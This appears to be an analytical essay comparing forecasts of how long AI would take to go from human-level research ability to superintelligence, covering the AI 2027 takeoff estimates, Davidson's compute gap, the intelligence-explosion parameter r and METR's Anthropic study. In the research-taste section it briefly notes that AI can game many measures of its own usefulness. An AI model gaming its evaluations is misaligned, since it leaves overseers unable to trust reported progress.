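*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, adds nine groups of people, from average humans to committees of experts. It uses four scales instead of one because some tests are easy for people but hard for AI, and others are the reverse. In scientific knowledge, AI has probably passed every group. On one chemistry test, the best model scores 81% and the experts 43%. These tests mostly reward knowing a lot of facts, which makes the result less impressive.

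In long practical tasks, such as software projects, the best models reached the level of a skilled generalist around August 2026, and the lab expects them to surpass a committee of experts by mid-2027. In abstract puzzles, they were also near that level, and the lab expects them to reach the top performers by mid-2028. These forecasts imply that AI needs about one to two years to go from the level of a skilled generalist to the top of the human range.

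Greenblatt's figures imply something similar. He puts the median employee of an AI company about 1.5 standard deviations above the median of the wider field, and the best few researchers 4.5 above it. At 1.2 standard deviations per order of magnitude, closing that gap of 3 takes 2.5 orders of magnitude, or about two years.

The agreement is encouraging but weak, because the human scores for practical tasks come from only a few measurements. Four of the lab's ten runs also placed the human groups differently, with AI about to pass all of them in practical tasks but still below the average person in puzzles. GPT-6.2 Astra has since nearly solved ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests that define the puzzle scale, so the forecast of 2028 may be too late.

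*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* makes a more basic objection to all these scales: their steps are not equal amounts of ability. If your rival's chance of beating you on a maths test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, a statistical model may treat the two rises as equal steps, but we have no reason to think your rival gained the same amount of mathematical ability each time. SDs have the same problem. They measure how rare a level of skill is among people, and we cannot observe the frequency of a level that no person has reached.

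Greenblatt accepts part of this, agreeing that in some fields being 6 SDs better than the best person might achieve little more than being the best. He thinks AI research is more promising, because the best researchers at an AI company seem to accomplish much more than the median one. But 6 SDs is more than the entire gap between the median professional and the best, and the returns to skill could diminish soon above the best human level, even if they show no sign of diminishing below it.

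### How many years the conversion implies

Greenblatt does not calculate how long clearly superhuman AI would take at the ordinary pace of progress, so the following sum is our own. It divides the distance above the best human by the two rates:

years = SDs above the best human / (1.2 SDs per order of magnitude × 1.2 orders of magnitude per year).

The result depends on where superintelligence begins. In a profession of 2 million people, the best person is 5 SDs above the median. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) repeats the AI Futures Project's rule that a superintelligence must lead the best person by twice that gap, or 10 SDs. A lead of 2 SDs would already match the best person in that profession across 400,000 Earths, so some people might call that superintelligence. A threshold of 4 SDs falls between the two.

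| Lead over the best human | Orders of magnitude needed | Years at 1.2 orders a year | Years if spending on computing power stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 SDs | 1.7 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 4 SDs | 3.3 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| 10 SDs | 8.3 | 6.9 | 12.8 |

The calculation assumes that the inputs to AI research keep growing at their past rate and that returns do not diminish, so that the tenth SD takes no more input than the first. The first assumption is hard to believe for the longest distance. Spending on computing power that grew 2.5-fold a year would increase about 600-fold in seven years. Even starting from $200 billion a year, it would pass $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy. The last column of the table therefore uses only the other two trends that Genewein and colleagues describe, cheaper hardware and better algorithms, which together give 4.5-fold growth a year, or 0.65 orders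 of magnitude.

The slope, meaning the number of SDs gained per order of magnitude, matters just as much. At the 4 SDs that AlphaGo Zero suggests, AI would gain a 10-SD lead in about two years. At the 0.3 to 0.7 SDs of chess programs above the human range, it would need roughly 12 to 28 years. The calculation also leaves out any extra speed from AI doing the research. Greenblatt guesses six orders of magnitude in the first year, which is five times the ordinary rate. At that pace, even 10 SDs would take less than a year and a half.

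Greenblatt also suggests a method that avoids effective compute. Once AI can do all of a company's research, we could look back at how long AI took to go from the level of the company's median employee to that of its best few researchers, correct for any help AI gave, and extrapolate. If those 3 SDs took two years of ordinary progress, AI was gaining 1.5 SDs a year, close to the 1.44 in our calculation. If they took three years, it was gaining 1 SD a year, and a 10-SD lead would take ten years. This method seems better because it uses AI's actual progress in the skill that matters, but nobody can apply it until AI matches the best researchers.

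The AI Futures Project has already tried something similar with the data available. It estimated how quickly AI's research taste (its skill at choosing and learning from experiments) improves with effective compute by looking at how fast AIs had moved through the human range on various measures. This rate was lower than its April 2025 forecast implied, which is the main reason the project now considers a very fast takeoff less likely.

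### The distance from partial to full automation

A better-known estimate in effective compute is for a different gap. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, compared an AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, with one that could readily do all of them as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that businesses could profitably adapt to the AI within a year if they made this a priority. Davidson's best guess was that training the second AI would take four orders of magnitude more effective compute than training the first, a difference he called the effective FLOP gap (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation).

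Davidson's range for the gap is very wide, from about one to eight orders of magnitude. Scott Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten gives one to nine, with the most probability around four. The upper limit comes from two of Davidson's estimates. His median guess was that training human-level AI with 2020 methods would take 10³⁶ operations. He also thought that a model trained with 10²⁷, about 300 times more than the best model of the time, would still be unable to do even 20% of tasks. The gap must therefore be smaller than the nine orders of magnitude between those two figures.

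Within that limit, the evidence supports different estimates of the gap. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computing power to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would take about five orders of magnitude more computing power. Extrapolating from human brain size suggests only one or two. That estimate is probably too low, because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, while an AI can be excellent at some tasks and useless at the rest. On the other hand, the tasks in a job are often so interdependent that an AI needs most of a worker's abilities before it can take over even a fifth of the work, which would make the gap smaller.

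No experiment shows how to weigh these considerations. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* makes the same complaint about forecasts of automated AI research, where people have to rely on "vibes" to estimate how much computing power would match the best researchers.

To turn the gap into years, Davidson first assumed that AI gave no help. Effective compute would then grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, so four orders would take eight years. In a fuller simulation, where AI gradually takes over research and raises economic output, the time fell to five years. Davidson then ran the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The median was about three years, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than twelve and a half years.

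Effective compute has grown about twice as fast as Davidson assumed. At 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, AI would cross a gap of four orders of magnitude in a little over three years, even if AI didn't help with the research. The AI Futures Project reports that putting the newer growth rates into Davidson's model moves its median date for human-level AI from around 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

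These years cover the approach to human level and end when AI can do every cognitive task as well as a professional. Greenblatt's conversion begins at roughly that point, so we cannot use the four orders of magnitude to estimate the step from there to superintelligence. The gap may also be a poor measure of the distance between weak and strong workers, because an AI that does 20% of tasks might do them better than anyone alive and be unable to do the other 80%.

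Although it was not his focus, Davidson guessed that AI would go from human level to superintelligence in less than a year. His main reason was that AI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold, when software efficiency was already doubling about once a year. If ten times the effort meant ten times the pace, efficiency would double ten times in a year, a gain of three orders of magnitude. By Greenblatt's conversion, that is worth 3.6 SDs. An AI that started level with the best human would easily pass the 2-SD threshold and come close to 4, but would fall well short of 10. Davidson defined superintelligence as AI that "very significantly surpasses humans" at nearly all cognitive tasks, which could mean any of these levels.

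## The gap measured in years of human research

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would need to get from human-level AI to superintelligence without help from AI. Their takeoff forecast accompanied *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which superintelligence arrives in December 2027. It is probably the most direct estimate so far of how much research the step would take.

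The forecast begins with a thought experiment in which an AI company has just built an AI that codes as well as its best employee, but nobody may use it for research. The company can't hire more researchers, add hardware, or train a new AI with more computing power than the last one took, so all further progress has to come from better algorithms and data. Human-only years are the years the company would need to make a given advance under these conditions.

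One human-only year is a year of work by the whole research staff. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a leading company in 2027 to be able to run the equivalent of 50,000 automated researchers, roughly 30 times its human research staff. That implies a human staff of about 1,700, so 19 human-only years would be about 32,000 researcher-years.

### The four milestones

1. A superhuman coder matches the company's best coder on all the coding in AI research. People still choose most of the experiments.
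2. A superhuman AI researcher matches the best human AI researcher at the whole job.
3. A superintelligent AI researcher is above the best human researcher by twice the gap between the company's median researcher and its best.
4. A superintelligence has a similar lead at every cognitive task, measured against a whole profession instead of one company.

For each of the first three milestones, the company must also be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has human researchers, with each copy finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best person. The AIs at the first two milestones are "superhuman" only in speed and computing efficiency, since their work is only as good as that of the best people. In AI research, the gap between the best human and clearly superhuman AI therefore starts at the second milestone.

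### Where the years come from

For the step from coder to researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered what the coder might still lack.

| What the superhuman coder lacks | Probability | Human-only years (80% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | 0 |
| Skills it could learn from new practice tasks, with no more computing power | 25% | 2 (1 to 4) |
| Skills that would take much more computing power to train | 30% | About 5 (2 to 15) |
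| Something that needs a scientific advance, such as learning from less data | 30% | About 5 (2 to 15) |

They combined these into a 15% chance that the gap is zero years and otherwise a median of 4 years, with an 80% range of 1.5 to 10. The probabilities and the years are both guesses. For the scientific advance, they reason that AI researchers have overcome similar barriers in years rather than decades, and give the past decade of game-playing programs as an example. But developers' computing power grew every year of that decade, and the thought experiment rules out such growth.

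The estimate for the next step, from the best human level to a superintelligent researcher, comes from a formula. It assumes that each doubling of all the research effort so far multiplies the value of an AI's work by a fixed factor. A gap in skill that is twice as large then needs twice as many doublings. If *S* is the effort it took to match the company's median researcher, and *m* is the further effort needed to match its best, the next step takes

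(*S* + *m*) × [((*S* + *m*)/*S*)² − 1] years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland set *S* at 10 years of research at the 2025 pace and *m* at 5, which gives 15 × (1.5² − 1), or about 19 years. Their 80% range for this step is 2.3 to 380 years, and nearly all of that spread comes from uncertainty about *m*. If *m* is 1, the formula gives 2.3 years, and if *m* is 25, it gives 394. They derived *m* mainly from their four-year estimate for the previous step, so an error in that estimate would affect this one too.

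Setting *m* at 5 also implies very high returns to research. According to their survey, the best researchers would make progress about five times as fast as median ones, and the AI would close that gap with 0.6 doublings of effort. Each doubling of effort would bring about four doublings of research speed. Davidson's best guess was two in 2022, later lowered to 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland think these figures are too low because they mostly measure how much more efficiently AI can reach an old level of performance, while new methods can also reach levels that old ones never would. They give the example of Magnus Carlsen, who could study chess for billions of years without matching the best programs.

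They measured the last step in units of the step before it. Beating the best professional in a whole field by the required margin should take slightly less than one unit. Extending that lead to all other cognitive tasks should take about half a unit, because they expect skill at AI research to carry over. They raised the total from 1.25 units to 1.5 to allow for changing returns. With median inputs, the formula gives 80 years of human-only research. Their simulation, which varies the inputs, gives a median of 95 years, with an 80% range from 2.4 years to a million. They think the upper end is too high, though they can imagine software progress nearly stopping if hardware stays fixed.

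The three medians add up to 118 human-only years, or about 200,000 researcher-years for a staff of 1,700. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a notice that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment. The warning is fair, since *S*, *m* and the 1.5 units are not measurements.

### From 118 years to about one

The forecast converts human-only years into calendar time using a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI's help than without it. The multiplier is 5 at the first milestone, then 25, 250 and 2,000.

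With a superhuman coder, the company would write code perhaps 100 times faster, but its researchers would still have to decide what to try next and wait for experiments to run. Kokotajlo and Lifland listed ways to reduce these delays. Temporarily giving all the chips to the most important project might speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3, and catching bugs and failed experiments early might speed it up by a factor of 1.2 to 2. All the factors together came to 5.8, which they lowered to 5.

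They estimated the multiplier for the superhuman AI researcher in three ways. The first used a longer list of factors and gave 417, which they thought was too high. The second starts with researchers who work 30 times as fast. Each would have a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought, which cuts the gain to about 7. Having more researchers would then multiply the gain by 3, and having better ones would multiply it by 2.5, but having so many copies of one mind might reduce the total by about half, to 26. The third method adjusts a survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies and gives 24.

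The agreement between the estimates of 26 and 24 is weaker evidence than it looks, because both use the same factor of 2.5 for better workers. That factor comes from a survey of eight of the forecasters' friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The median answer was that a company staffed entirely by researchers as good as its best would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed by median researchers. Better research taste alone accounted for a factor of 3.25.

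The next multiplier comes from the same survey. A superintelligent researcher is two such jumps above the best human, so the multiplier rises by a factor of 3.25², or about ten, to 250. The forecasters guessed another factor of eight for superintelligence.

Suppose that the multiplier rises exponentially from *a* to *b* while the company does *H* human-only years of work. When it has done a fraction *x* of the work, the multiplier is *a*(*b*/*a*)^*x*. Dividing each small piece of work by the multiplier at that point and adding up the results gives

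calendar time = *H*(1 − *a*/*b*) / (*a* ln(*b*/*a*)).

For the middle step this is 19 × 0.9 / (25 × 2.303), or about 0.3 years.

| Step | Human-only years | Multiplier | Years by the formula | Median in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

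The first row differs because the simulation includes the 15% chance of zero years. Including it lowers the median to 3.4 human-only years, and the formula then gives 0.34. Kokotajlo and Lifland confirm that they interpolate exponentially, but describe the multiplier as changing "over time". If it rose exponentially with calendar time instead of with progress, the last two steps would take 0.19 and 0.11 years. Their published results fit a multiplier that rises with progress.

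The formula gives 0.9 years in total. In the forecast, the median time from superhuman coder to superintelligence is 13 months. This is somewhat more than the sum of the three medians because a few outcomes are extremely long. If superhuman coders arrived in March 2027, the 80% range for superintelligence would run from June 2027 to after 2100.

The total time depends more on some inputs than others. If the best researchers' taste were worth a factor of 2 instead of 3.25, the later multipliers would fall to about 100 and 350, but the total would rise only to about 1.3 years. If the multiplier stopped at 25, however, the whole distance would take about five years, and if it stopped at 5, it would take about 24 years. At Davidson's lower estimate of the returns to research, 1.2 doublings of speed per doubling of effort, the middle step alone would take about 520 human-only years and eight calendar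 years.

Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also estimated the middle step. Their combined medians were 11.5 years of human-only research and one calendar year with AI's help, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19 and 0.3. They thought AI would speed up the work about 12 times on average, while Kokotajlo and Lifland's medians imply about 60 times.

### Why the human-only years are so many

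The earlier calculation in SDs gave about seven years for a lead of this size if spending on AI keeps growing at its recent rate. The estimate in human-only years is so much higher because the thought experiment removes all growth in the inputs. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of current AI progress to computing power for training, and a company with fixed hardware would lose that half.

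A fixed staff also takes longer each time to double the total effort. In the forecast, reaching the best human level takes 15 years' worth of research. The same staff would need another 15 years to double that, 30 more to double it again and 60 more for the next doubling. With median inputs, superintelligence takes 114 years' worth in total, so the staff would have to work for 99 more years after reaching the best human level.

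Going from 15 to 114 is only 2.9 doublings. If growth in staff and computing power doubled the total every two years, that would take about six years. So even if AI didn't help with research, we should not expect to wait a century for superintelligence, because companies would keep hiring and buying chips.

### Objections to the forecast

The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* praises the forecast as forthright and thorough but doubts that it is strong evidence for any particular date. Most of the forecast's guesses come one after another, so confidence in the result should be much lower than confidence in any single step. The essay's author could not follow the argument for the 95 years at all.

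Its main objection is to the multipliers. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, holds that if a fraction *s* of the original work cannot be sped up, the whole job can never go more than 1/*s* times as fast. A multiplier of 2,000 therefore requires that at most 0.05% of the work stay at human speed. AI research includes many activities, such as cleaning data, designing tests and managing training runs, and some will be harder to automate than others.

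Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated this objection. They argued that even if running experiments took half of the researchers' time and AI did not speed it up, progress could still more than double if AI chose much better experiments, because researchers would need fewer of them. This partly answers the objection, since Amdahl's law assumes that the work itself stays the same. The critic answered that progress in AI depends on too many different activities for better choices to make up for every delay.

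A commenter on the essay imagined a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times faster. Mathematics needs no experiments, so the commenter expected progress to speed up more than 1,000 times, even though mathematicians, too, do many kinds of work. On this view, the critic should have focused on the shortage of computing power for experiments.

The critic conceded that the point about Amdahl's law rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. A superhuman AI researcher would probably have to match the best people at almost everything except vision, so few tasks would hold it back. But this makes the earlier guess of four years harder to believe, because getting from an excellent coder to a second milestone that includes so many skills could take much longer. The critic said they might return to the human-only estimates for the early stages, where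 this problem is greatest.

One of the forecasters, replying to the essay, rejected the objection about bottlenecks but accepted another, that people who plan a complicated project usually underestimate how long it will take. Breaking the path to superintelligence into a few milestones resembles planning, so the forecast may have the same bias. A longer critique, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, covers only the date of the first superhuman coder, not the years after it.

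### The model that replaced it

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes a new model that the AI Futures Project published in December 2025. The model simulates how research effort improves AI and how better AI adds to research effort. This simulation replaces the earlier separate guesses of how many years each step would take with only human researchers.

The simulation has three stages. The first ends with an automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. The modellers estimate when this will happen by extrapolating METR's measurements of the length of software tasks AI can complete. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows what length of task would amount to full automation. They added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue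 and the other on how much AI speeds up those companies' software engineers.

In the second stage, AI's research taste catches up with the best human's, which makes it a superhuman AI researcher. In the third stage, AI does all the research until intelligence approaches its limits. Extra coding ability matters less and less as the company runs short of computing power for experiments, so the speed of the third stage depends mostly on research taste.

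Two relationships produce most of the results:

research effort = research taste × rate of experiments

growth rate of software efficiency = research effort / *E*^*β*,

where *E* is software efficiency and *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Research taste grows in proportion to effective compute raised to the power *m*. If the company's hardware and rate of experiments stay fixed, effective compute grows only through *E*, and the growth rate is proportional to *E*^(*m* − *β*).

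If *m* is greater than *β*, taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, and progress keeps accelerating without more chips or better coding. The modellers call this a taste-only singularity. If *m* is smaller, progress slows unless something else speeds it up. Each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed then takes 2^(*β*/*m* − 1) times as long as the one before. Lifland's median values are 0.315 for *β* and 0.248 for *m*, so each doubling takes 20% longer. In the AI 2027 forecast, each doubling took about 70% as long as the previous one.

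Going from a multiplier of 25 to one of 2,000 takes a little over six doublings. If the first doubling takes three months, six doublings take about nine months at the old ratio and two and a half years at the new one.

Lifland is very uncertain about these values. In 38% of the simulations the doublings get faster through taste alone, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in the AI 2027 forecast. The fastest runs go from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence within months. In other runs the acceleration fades, and the company reaches superintelligence only after adding a lot more computing power. Because the new model lets computing power grow, it gives lower probabilities than the old forecast to both very fast and very slow takeoffs.

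| Time from automated coder to superintelligence | Probability in the simulations | Lifland's own probability |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |

Lifland's own probabilities are higher than the model's because it leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips and with the rest of the economy. Companies with plenty of AI labour could also switch to kinds of research that need fewer experiments. A reader who discussed the model with its makers reports medians of five years in the simulations, two years in Lifland's overall judgement and one and a half in Kokotajlo's. Because the adjustment from five years to two is large, the final forecast still depends heavily on intuition.

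The project has since shortened its forecasts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites the project's estimate that going from an automated coder to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would take 1.5 years at full speed. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

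### What readers questioned in the new model

One reader noticed that small changes to the assumed trend in task length, which should matter only in the first stage, lengthened the time from automated coder to superintelligence from 2.7 years to more than four. The modellers replied that these changes mostly delay the takeoff until computing power is growing more slowly. To check, they changed two different assumptions so that each delayed the automated coder to about the start of 2040. In both cases superintelligence followed four years and two months later, so the crossing time in this model depends partly on when the crossing starts.

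The reader also had no idea whether taste could realistically keep improving so far beyond the human range. The model assumes that a researcher 3.1 SDs above the median gets 3.7 times as much progress from each experiment as the median researcher. If that person is the best human, a superintelligence with taste at 9.3 SDs would get 3.7³, or about 51, times as much as the median researcher. The modellers answered that their formula includes an upper limit on taste, and that a survey of 12 people fits the exponential pattern within the human range. The survey is only weak evidence that the pattern continues three times as far from the median.

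Treating taste as a general ability also drew the objection that researchers learn which experiments are worth running by seeing how earlier ones turned out, and that this knowledge goes out of date as the field moves on. If so, reading every textbook would give an AI only a one-time gain, and a fixed supply of chips would limit its taste as well as its experiments, because its judgement can't improve much faster than it gets results to learn from.

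### Judgement that is hard to check

In *AI Takeoff*, the LessWrong user ronbodkin (2026) splits research taste in the AI Futures Project's model into two skills. The first, transfer, is judging which gains from small experiments will survive in a full-sized training run. The second, validity, is judging whether a better test score means the AI is really more useful or inventive. An AI can practise transfer because each large run shows whether it was right. Validity is harder to learn because feedback from real-world use comes slowly and AI can game many of the measures.

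In the project's model, research taste improves by 3 SDs for every year of progress at the 2025 pace. ronbodkin keeps this rate for transfer but assumes only 0.5 SDs a year for validity. Under the December 2025 model's conversion, an improvement of 3 SDs makes each experiment about 3.5 times as valuable, while 0.5 SDs makes it less than 25% more valuable. With ronbodkin's rates, AI that outperforms top experts arrives in February 2029. With 3 SDs a year for both skills, it arrives in June 2027, close to the project's median of July 2027.

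The 20-month difference shows how much depends on one assumption, and 0.5 is a guess. But two recent tests suggest that the skills are distinct. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had 20 models design experiments for eight research problems while a separate AI wrote the code. Sherburn also recruited 24 experts and compared the models with the best expert attempt at each problem. A model that reaches the expert score with half the computing power counts as having twice the expert's taste. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 times the expert level, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37.

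On this measure, models' taste has doubled about every three months since December 2025. That is a 16-fold increase per year, far faster than 3 SDs a year would imply. But if Sherburn instead compares the models' final scores, the trend doesn't speed up, and doubling takes 14.6 months. Each problem also came with a score to improve, so the models did not have to decide which problems were worth solving.

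*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something closer to validity by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better and comparing their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers on 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other human researchers. This fits the idea that AI's judgement is weaker where nobody can quickly check the answer, though it does not show how fast that judgement is improving. The test also could not identify a model with better judgement than the researchers, because it treated the researchers' preferences as the right answers.

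## Whether AI that does research shortens the gap

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that a century of human-only research would take about one calendar year, assuming that AI would do most of the work and keep getting better at it. This requires AI to add a great deal of research effort, and the extra effort to keep producing results after the easier discoveries have run out. Economic models of technological progress can help forecasters assess the second condition. Forecasters had mostly surveys and guesses about the first until November 2026, when METR published what its staff had found inside Anthropic.

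### Doublings of software per doubling of research

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) imagine that AI can do every task in AI research and that the stock of chips then stays fixed, so only software can improve. Software here means everything apart from the chips, including algorithms, training methods, data and the programs that let a model use tools. They define a doubling of software as an improvement that raises the AIs' research output as much as running twice as many copies of them would.

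Let *r* be the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, counting all the work anybody has ever put in. One more doubling of software then needs 1/*r* doublings of cumulative effort, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new work as the one before. Meanwhile the AI workforce has become twice as productive. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

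2^(1/*r*) / 2.

If *r* is exactly 1, the factor is 1 and software keeps doubling at a steady pace. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, which Eth and Davidson call a software intelligence explosion. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and progress fizzles out.

For illustration, they assume that the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month. Efficiency was doubling about every six months when they wrote, and a company able to train a leading model could already run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. They guessed that this much extra labour would cut the doubling time to a month or two. The table shows progress from that first one-month doubling under two values of *r*.

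| Doubling | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 41 days | 24 days |
| Third | 55 days | 19 days |
| Fourth | 74 days | 15 days |
| Fifth | 100 days | 12 days |
| All five (a 32-fold gain) | 10 months | 3.3 months |
| Ten doublings (a 1,000-fold gain) | 4.5 years | 4.4 months |

At *r* = 1.5, the formula even allows infinitely many doublings in under five months, which is impossible because a fixed set of chips can only do so much. As software approaches that limit, *r* must fall towards zero. How far AI gets therefore depends on how distant the limit is, and Eth and Davidson think it is probably far off. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and adulthood, while developers in early 2025 were already using nearly 10²⁶ to train the largest models. Learning is therefore possible with much less computation than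 today's models use, but we can't tell from this comparison how much research it would take to discover how to do it.

Progress could be fast for a while even if *r* is below 1. In one of their examples, the first doubling takes three days and *r* is 0.9. The first year brings about five years' worth of progress at the 2025 pace, the second brings one and a half, and the third brings one. If a year of ordinary progress is worth about 1.44 SDs, as converted earlier, an AI that started level with the best human would lead by about 7 SDs after the first year and by more than 9 after the second. It would pass the 10-SD lead in the AI Futures Project's definition during the third. So AI could go from the level of the best human to superintelligence within a few years without an explosion, if automation made research much faster at the start.

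The model measures research output rather than skill, so a thousandfold gain could mean a thousand times as many researchers who are no cleverer than before. Such a workforce might meet Google DeepMind's definition of superintelligence, which compares AI with large groups of experts, but it would not meet definitions that require each AI to be far better than the best person.

### What *r* has been so far

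Researchers can estimate *r* before AI does any of the research, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Most of the estimates that Eth and Davidson use come from Epoch AI. For image recognition, Epoch AI measured how quickly the computing power needed to train a program to a given accuracy fell between 2012 and 2022. It used the number of people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning as a proxy for research effort.

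| Field | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last estimate, 4, is the roughest. It comes from dividing the median class of algorithm's improvement on large problems, 28% a year, by the growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates, about 7% a year. Chess, which has the longest record of progress past the human champions, is the only field in the table with an estimate below 1.

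Language models matter more than any of these fields, but Eth and Davidson had only a preliminary result for them, from Epoch AI, that *r* is at least as high as for image recognition. They then adjusted the figures upwards because better ways of using a finished model and new abilities that efficiency measurements miss might each double *r*. Their best guess was that *r* is between 1 and 4.

The part of that guess above 1 depends almost entirely on the adjustments or on fields far from modern AI. The range for image recognition alone includes values above and below 1, and the number of authors is a poor measure of effort if the average author has become better or worse. At Davidson's later best guess of 1.2, each doubling takes 89% as long as the one before, and a 1,000-fold gain takes a little over six months.

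### Whether a shortage of chips would stop it

Every estimate of *r* comes from a period when computing power grew quickly. Researchers use computing power to test their ideas, so some of the progress credited to people may have come from more and bigger experiments. With a fixed stock of chips, millions of AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

A rough calculation shows how much is at stake. Suppose that research depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments:

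research effort = √(labour × computing power for experiments).

If we also assume that computing power doubled whenever the number of researchers did, the estimate of 1.4 for image recognition describes what happened when both inputs doubled. If only labour doubles, effort rises by a factor of √2, or half a doubling, and *r* falls to 0.7, so progress slows down instead of accelerating.

Eth and Davidson reply first that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If researchers could train a model as capable as GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. In the calculation, if doubling software also halves the compute needed per experiment, the same chips can run twice as many. Both inputs double again, and *r* returns to 1.4. The disagreement is therefore about whether the compute needed for a useful experiment falls as fast as software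 improves. Eth and Davidson concede that it may not, because the experiments that matter may grow along with the best models. They say that a company working on GPT-12 may learn little from testing a model the size of GPT-3, and may have to train something more like GPT-10.

They also expect AI to learn more from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But these were predictions about a known method, and a new method may behave differently at a larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that most past efficiency gains depend on scale, which suggests that this is a serious problem.

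Another reply is that abundant AI labour would improve the experiments themselves. It could catch bugs before a run starts, stop runs once the answer is clear and study every result in depth. AI researchers could also concentrate on work that needs little computing power, such as adjusting finished models or writing better instructions for them. Most speculatively, they might design AI by hand instead of training it. Developers abandoned that approach when computing power grew much faster than the supply of researchers, but Eth and Davidson point out that in their scenario the supply of researchers would grow much faster than computing power.

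Time is a separate limit, because training a leading model can take months, whereas at *r* = 1.5 the fifth doubling takes 12 days. Companies could use more efficient algorithms to shorten training runs, but then they could not use the same gains to train smarter models. Eth and Davidson conclude that shortages of chips and time would slow progress without necessarily preventing an explosion. That seems right, but an *r* of 1.2 leaves very little margin for any slowdown.

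### Other routes past human level

Genewein and colleagues' report for Google DeepMind describes four pathways from human-level AI to superintelligence. One is recursive improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. The other three could work even if *r* were well below 1.

- **Scaling.** Developers keep building the same kind of AI with more effective compute. If recent trends last until the end of the decade, effective compute will be about 1,000 times what it is now.
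- **Paradigm shifts.** Researchers find a new approach to AI that works better than the present one.
- **Collectives.** Superintelligence emerges from very large numbers of AIs working together. Ten more years of recent trends would multiply effective compute by ten billion, enough to run more copies of an AI than there are people for every copy that runs today.
- **Recursive improvement.** AI speeds up AI research, partly or completely. It may already be contributing by producing training data for its successors.

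These pathways can operate at the same time, and each could be slowed. Companies may be unable to keep increasing their spending on chips 2.5-fold a year. High-quality training data may run out, though models might generate more by acting in simulations and the real world. More capable AIs may need much more computing power per copy, which would leave less for large collectives, and companies may use a large share of their chips for research. Ability may also level off as effective compute grows, so that each further step takes ten times as much compute.

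When *r* is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Genewein and colleagues point out that friction usually slows such growth long before it nears infinity, and the curve ends up S-shaped. Nobody knows at what point on the curve that would happen for AI research. Genewein and colleagues recommend tracking this with measurements, and companies have started to publish some.

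### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study so far of whether AI is speeding up an AI company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

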